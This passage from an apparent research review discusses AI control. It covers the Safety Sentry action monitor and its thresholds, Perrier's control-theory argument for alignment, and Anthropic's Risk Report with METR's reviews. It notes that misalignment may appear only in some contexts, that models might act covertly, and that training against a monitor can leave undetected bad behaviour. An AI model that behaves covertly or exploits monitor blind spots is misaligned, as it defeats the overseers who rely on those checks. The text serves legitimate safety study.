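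Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, directly compared a specialised monitor with general models. For each action an agent proposes, the monitor decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. To build the monitor, they trained a small language model on 7,767 labelled actions from eight office services and several public benchmarks, keeping a ninth service, for email, out of the training data.

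| Monitor | Accuracy on the main test | Accuracy on the unfamiliar email service |
|---|---|---|
| The same small model before training | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 80.8% |
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 85.4% |

Safety Sentry's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 18 percentage points to less than 5 on the unfamiliar email service. Part of the larger lead probably comes from training examples that showed where the labellers draw the line between asking and acting, which the general models didn't have. The smaller lead may be partly luck, because the two monitors differed by only nine actions if the test had 198, a size that fits the reported percentages.

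Specialised training made a bigger difference when the right decision depended on the user. Chen and colleagues added notes about users' preferences that changed the correct answer, such as a cautious user's wish to confirm every permanent change. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on these cases fell from 72.5% to 56.5%, while Safety Sentry's fell only from 88.4% to 87.0%.

Safety Sentry is one monitor for all the services, and an operator can adjust it to each service much as an engineer schedules a gain. If refusal is the most probable of the three decisions, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

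q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q is at least a threshold τ. The value of τ that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing service. Suppose the model gives "execute" a probability of 54%, "ask" 36% and "refuse" 10%. Then q is 0.6, so the action goes ahead in the database and ticketing services, but the password manager's user has to approve it.

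This arrangement could avoid much of the handover problem, because the same monitor keeps the whole record and only one number changes. A wrong regime label might make the monitor execute an action when it should ask, but it cannot make the monitor allow an action it would otherwise refuse.

Neither experiment compares a set of specialist monitors and a regime detector with one general monitor trained on the same data. A fair comparison must include the detector's mistakes. Suppose each specialist misses 2% of harmful actions in its own regime and 30% in any other, and the detector is wrong 5% of the time. Together, the specialists would miss 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4%. A general monitor that misses 3% everywhere would be better unless the detector's error rate were below about 3.6%.

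### Should alignment researchers adopt control theory?

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that control theory should be central to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He thinks too much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or combine. He divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from hardware to society, and proposes local controllers for them. Each controller would come with a guarantee that designers of the next layer could rely on, such as a set of reachable states or a limit on a probability. These guarantees would do the same job as the postconditions in a switched system.

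Perrier's toy example shows how much information the approach needs. It represents a model's safety score as y = cᵀw + v, where c is a known list of numbers, w lists the model's weights and v is random noise. Because c is known, standard formulas give the best correction to the weights. But nobody knows such a c for a real language model, and a score that depends on billions of weights is unlikely to be a weighted sum of them.

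He answers objections about complexity by saying that control theorists have methods for uncertain and partly observed systems, and that even approximate models can provide useful limits. Engineers can use those methods because they can usually say how wrong their model might be. An aircraft designer, for instance, may know that the elevator's force is within 10% of the predicted value. Nobody has a comparable figure for a language model's behaviour in a new situation.

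Feedback also reduces the need to get everything right at the start. An autopilot doesn't need to forecast every gust, because it corrects the aircraft's course after each one. Similarly, developers of an AI system that keeps learning could test it after each round of training and correct small deviations before they grew. They could pause the system during the tests, which would avoid the delays that make feedback dangerous in an aircraft.

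Critics reply that a controller needs a target and a measurement of the distance from it, and that alignment has no agreed target and no reliable measurement. If developers had both, they could train the model towards the target directly and would have little need for control theory. Feedback also cannot correct for a faulty sensor. If an airspeed sensor reads 10 metres per second too low, an autopilot set to hold 200 will hold 210. Likewise, training a model until a monitor stops raising alarms may leave bad behaviour that the monitor does not detect. Perrier accepts that models may exploit a badly specified objective, but points out that this affects any method based on optimisation. That is a fair defence of control theory against other methods, but it does not provide the missing measurement.

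The critics have the better argument about alignment as a whole, because a Lyapunov function for good values would require a way to measure those values, which nobody has. Their objection is much weaker for narrow targets. "No deletion without an approval" has a precise meaning, and a server can record every violation. Control theory can help with such targets even if it never provides a general theory of alignment.

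### How strong the evidence is now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk from the company's models is low. Its main claims are judgements of likelihood. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects them in all contexts. It also expects little harm from undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some contexts, but acknowledges that this may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. This is a serious limitation for regime-by-regime verification, because a model could pass every test in one regime and behave badly in another.

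Another part of the argument is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, though Anthropic acknowledges they might be better at it than it believes. This is like calling an aircraft safe because it is too slow to reach the speed at which its controller fails. The argument may well be correct, but it gives no assurance about a faster aircraft. Evidence that the monitors work would carry over better to a more capable model, although the developer would still have to retest them.

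METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the company's reasoning but not check it against other internal records.

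Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments, and none altered their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which concerns the risks of AI systems that automate research, drew on much more non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is a regime boundary for the developer itself, and METR could not say for certain which side the models were on, even with extensive access.
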